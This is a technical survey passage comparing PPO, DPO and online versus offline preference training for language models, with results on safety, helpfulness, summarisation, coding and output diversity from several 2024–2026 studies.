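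In 2024, Xu and colleagues, who had tuned PPO on programming problems, also compared the two methods on chat. They trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, which contains 170,000 comparisons. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and judged the rest ties. A reward model not used in training scored PPO's answers 0.718 and DPO's 0.611. PPO scored almost as well without the extra controls, so tuning explains little of its lead on this dataset. The gap almost disappeared when GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the dataset's preferred responses, where PPO won 57% of the time and DPO 55%.

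The differences were larger on SafeRLHF. Xu and colleagues scored helpfulness relative to the model released with the dataset:

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
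| PPO, after tuning on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Tuning the reference model on the dataset's safe responses raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points but hardly changed PPO's. DPO therefore depended much more than PPO did on a good match between the starting model and the data. The paper's main comparison used the version of DPO trained without pairs in which both responses were safe, and this filtering accounts for some of PPO's lead in helpfulness in that comparison.

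Neither method was reliably stable in the same team's programming tests. DPO ruined the model on CodeContest, and poorly tuned PPO seriously damaged the model on APPS.

### Comparing policies at the same KL divergence

One method may score higher than another only because it has moved the policy further from the supervised model. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence from that model. Both used IPO's loss, so the runs differed only in where the responses came from. Offline training used a fixed dataset, while online training sampled pairs from the current policy and labeled them with a preference model trained on the same dataset.

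Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The policies had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter "golden" model supplied the original preferences and judged the results. On all four tasks, both online and offline policies improved and then got worse as they moved away from the supervised model. Online policies generally won more often at the same divergence from that model, and their best results were higher on every dataset, even though offline training had the advantage of being tried with many combinations of settings while online training used just one.

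Offline training was no safer, because an offline policy usually had to move further from the supervised model to reach the same win rate as an online one. No offline policy matched the best online one. The experiment did not include PPO, so it shows the value of fresh samples without the complications of a critic.

Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
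|---|---|---|
| Online training sees a wider range of responses | Save the data from an online run, shuffle it and train offline on it | Little improvement, except on general chat |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on responses from the final online policy | Win rates stayed low |
| Offline policies are worse than preference models at ranking responses | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Preference models ranked better, but a policy's accuracy did not predict its win rate |
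| Losses that contrast two responses work badly offline | Imitate the better response of each pair instead | The gap remained, except on general chat |
| The policies are too small | Train policies with up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The most informative test was to shuffle the data saved from an online run before training on it offline. Training offline on the data in its original order repeats the online run, so shuffling changes only when the policy sees each response. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling made the results much worse. A policy seems to learn most from comparisons between responses it is currently likely to write.

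This would also explain why excellent responses worked poorly as offline training data. The supervised model rarely wrote anything like them, so comparing two of them provided little information about its own answers. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the supervised model.

A policy can be better than another at ranking responses but worse at writing them. Offline policies learned to rank 60% to 70% of the stored response pairs correctly. Online policies ranked them no better than chance but wrote better responses.

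### What the preference data must cover

Song and colleagues provide a theoretical reason why DPO needs more from its data. They assume that the responses in the dataset come from the reference model. DPO's guarantee then requires global coverage, which means that some constant C satisfies

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

for every policy π, prompt x and response y. A policy can put all its probability on any one response, so the reference model must give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C.

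RLHF needs this limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, that divergence is 2R/β, the limit on the optimal policy's KL divergence described earlier. Let e be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. Up to a constant factor, the policy's shortfall on the RLHF objective is then at most

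DPO: C_global · √e

RLHF: C_local · √e

C_local is never larger than C_global and can be much smaller.

Without global coverage, DPO can give probability to responses the reference model never writes. Suppose A, B and C are the only possible responses, the best policy divides its probability between A and B, and the reference model never writes C. If β is 0.1 and DPO's implicit rewards for A and B are both 0.1 too low, each response has e^(−1), or 37%, of its ideal probability, and the other 63% must go to C. The DPO loss is unchanged because the difference between the rewards for A and B is the same. In RLHF, the KL penalty would be infinite for any policy that gives C nonzero probability.

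Real language models give every response some probability, so global coverage technically holds. But the required C is so large for long responses that the guarantee is almost useless. A KL limit still helps. If the reference model gives a piece of gibberish a probability of 10^(−100), a policy with a KL divergence of at most 20 nats from the reference can give it a probability of at most about 9%.

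The 9% is still an enormous increase over 10^(−100), so Song and colleagues have to assume that C_local is reasonably small. They also assume that the reward model's scores are bounded and that RLHF finds the best policy for those scores, so the theorem doesn't apply to a PPO run that breaks down.

Results from HyPO, a method that adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the model, support part of the argument. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO training lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. But HyPO performed worse than full online RLHF on summarization, so better control of KL divergence does not explain all of online training's advantage.

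### Why online training wins with the same data

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) argues that, in theory, online training should have no advantage over DPO. The reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO, and sampling from the policy creates no new human judgements. Passing the data through a reward model can lose information but cannot add any.

The paper proves this. Every policy defines a reward function (the sum of its token log-probabilities), and every reward function has an optimal policy. If the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, optimizing the reward that best fits the data gives the policy that best fits the data. RLHF and DPO should then produce the same result if both find the exact optimum. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the network can represent the best possible policy.

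The experiments contradicted this prediction. They used Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, and the same DPO loss and settings for online and offline training. For online training, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model selected the best and worst as a pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained policies' summaries with human-written ones. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates in its later version:

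| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A reward model trained on the original comparisons could thus improve a policy that DPO had already trained on the same comparisons. Offline DPO with two passes still did worse than online DPO, so online DPO's advantage did not come from extra training steps.

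The paper also finds evidence against several other explanations. Weaker control of KL divergence cannot be the whole cause, because both kinds of training used the same form of regularisation. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make optimisation easier. Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses, but this cannot be their only advantage, because they were also more accurate on new pairs from the training distribution.

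Another test replaced the original comparisons with pairs written by the supervised model and labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO starting from the supervised model did only about as well as offline DPO, although a further round starting from the offline DPO policy still helped. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that offline data works best when it resembles the current policy's own responses.

The paper's preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can use a limited number of comparisons to learn a fairly simple rule for what makes a summary good. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that is optimal under that rule. DPO has to use the comparisons directly to learn the more complicated skill of writing summaries, and it searches a much larger set of policies.

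Several results support this account. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters chose the best of several summaries almost as well as one with 6.9 billion, even when a 6.9-billion-parameter policy wrote the summaries. The advantage of online training also nearly vanished on two tasks where judging a summary should be about as hard as writing one. On the first, writing two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The second rewarded overlap with a hidden human summary, so a perfect judge would need to know that summary. Online training changed the score on this task from 0.354 to 0.352.

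These tests provide some evidence for the explanation, but shortening the summaries or changing the reward also changes the task in other ways. Attempts to disprove the explanation have failed, though all the main experiments use one kind of task and fairly small models.

### From offline to online DPO

DPO can also learn from fresh responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the online version as a repeated cycle:

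1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair.
4. The policy takes a DPO step on the new pairs.
5. The updated policy writes new responses.

Training with DPO on newly generated responses requires a reward model, or a program that checks answers, but no critic. Versions of the method differ mainly in how often they replace the model that writes the responses. Online DPO replaces it after every training update, and semi-online DPO does so less often, such as every 10 or 100 updates. Iterative DPO usually completes a pass over the whole dataset before generating a new one, and offline DPO never replaces its data.

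Xu and colleagues found that iterative DPO solved some of offline DPO's problems. On SafeRLHF, 86.7% of its answers were safe after one round and 99.9% after three, but its helpfulness score stayed near −3, well below PPO's. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 36% of the time and iterative DPO's 28%.

Iterative DPO did worse on programming, even though the labels came from running tests on the model's programs and were almost perfectly accurate. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 34.2% of introductory APPS problems after iterative DPO, down from 38.6% before, while with PPO it solved 44.4%. On CodeContest it solved 3.2% after iterative DPO, more than with offline DPO but far less than the supervised model.

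More frequent updates gave better results in the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and separately on ordinary chat requests, where a learned reward model scored them. The table shows accuracy on Math500, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 as judge, and the score on Arena-Hard, another chat test, with GPT-4o as judge:

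| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | Too unstable | Too unstable |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | Not reported | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved the model but did clearly worse than every other method. The differences between the online and semi-online results on Math500 were within the margin of error. Online DPO beat GRPO on AlpacaEval 2 and lost to it on Arena-Hard. Training on fresh responses therefore mattered much more than the choice between DPO's loss and GRPO's, and the responses did not have to come from the latest policy.

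The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, which limited how old the responses could be. One pass over the prompts took 32 updates, so with s at 100, the policy would have made about three passes over the same responses before getting new ones.

Online training also brought back some of the problems of reinforcement learning. On mathematics, entropy fell sharply under GRPO and under online and semi-online DPO. DPO has no critic, probability ratio or clipping, so a policy can lose entropy without any of these parts of PPO. Training the policy on its own samples is a more likely cause, although the objective can also favour narrow outputs. Lanchantin and colleagues tried an entropy bonus but had difficulty keeping entropy stable.

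Their results do not show that offline DPO preserves entropy. They measured entropy on the training responses, which in the offline run came from the original model, so they could have missed a loss of entropy in the trained policy's own responses.

When the reference model stayed fixed during online DPO on mathematics, responses sometimes became very short and the validation reward fell. Updating the reference along with the model that generated the responses reduced this risk. DPO runs also often diverged suddenly. Raising Adam's epsilon setting, which limits the optimiser's step size when gradients are close to zero, made this less common.

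On chat tasks, entropy fell less, but responses became longer because the reward model gave longer ones higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore adjusted rewards for length when choosing which version of each policy to test.

Fresh data seemed to reduce one DPO problem, the drop in the probability of preferred responses. On mathematics, this probability did not fall much, and adding a supervised term to the loss did not help. The policy had generated those responses itself, so DPO was no longer updating it on text it would rarely produce.

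### Which method keeps more variety

The most direct comparison of variety comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries differed in meaning. For policies trained only on Reddit data, the scores were:

| Training | Variety of meaning |
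|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.46 |
| GRPO | 0.35 |
| DPO | 0.24 |
| PPO | 0.21 |

PPO and DPO both removed about half of the variety. GRPO, which trains online like PPO, kept more, so offline training does not explain the differences in variety in this comparison. But the comparison did not match the policies on KL divergence or quality, so it does not show which algorithm would preserve the most variety at equal performance.

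The data could matter more than the algorithm. Karouzos and colleagues also adapted their models to news articles by using a larger model's summaries as the preferred responses. This greatly improved performance on news but caused mode collapse. The best news summaries from Llama-3.1-8B came from supervised training on this synthetic data, without preference training.

A second study by the same team followed the loss of variety through a full training process. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested the published versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety of meaning:

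| Version | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from reasoning written by only two other models and lost most of its variety before DPO began. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources, so DPO had more variety left to remove. DPO's effect therefore depended heavily on the earlier training. On a few mathematics and programming tasks, DPO slightly increased variety.

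Reinforcement learning removed little variety on average, but in the Instruct version it removed 37% of the pretrained model's variety on GSM8K. The training used checkable rewards and a variation of GRPO, so the small average loss is weak evidence about PPO with a learned reward model. On some tasks, RL-Zero scored high on variety because training had barely changed it. For example, it received no reward for creative writing, and its stories were as varied as the pretrained model's. Judges preferred those stories only about half the time, whereas they preferred the other two versions' stories more than 97% of the time.

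Variety is of little use if most of the answers are bad. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted only differences between acceptable outputs. Suppose a pretrained model writes 100 programs, of which 20 run, and all 20 do different things. After preference training, 80 of 100 run, but they do only 40 different things. The valid programs are less varied as a group, but the user has twice as many distinct ones to choose from.

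Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Models trained with preferences or reinforcement learning usually produced more distinct acceptable outputs than supervised or pretrained ones, even when ordinary measures showed a loss of variety. In programming, reinforcement learning made the wording and structure of the code more uniform without reducing the variety of what the programs did. The study is less useful for ranking PPO against DPO because some of its models differ in more than the algorithm. For Llama 2, it compared Meta's PPO-trained chat model with a DPO model from the separate Tulu project.

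### What developers use in 2026

Developers often combine offline and online training. The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 both go through supervised training, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For Think, Karouzos and colleagues report about 200,000 preference pairs in the DPO stage and about 105,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning stage, which has no KL penalty. Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both use GRPO, which doesn't need PPO's critic.

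Offline training remains attractive when each sample takes a lot of work to generate. A research agent may need many searches and web pages to complete one attempt, and online training requires new attempts throughout the run. *OffSeeker* (2026) instead trains such an agent with supervised learning followed by offline DPO. The supervised agent makes several attempts at each task, and another language model scores them. Pairing each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst gives four pairs per task, or about 21,000 in total. Because the agent wrote both attempts in every pair, the data is close to its own behaviour at the start of DPO, which is desirable given Tang and colleagues' results.
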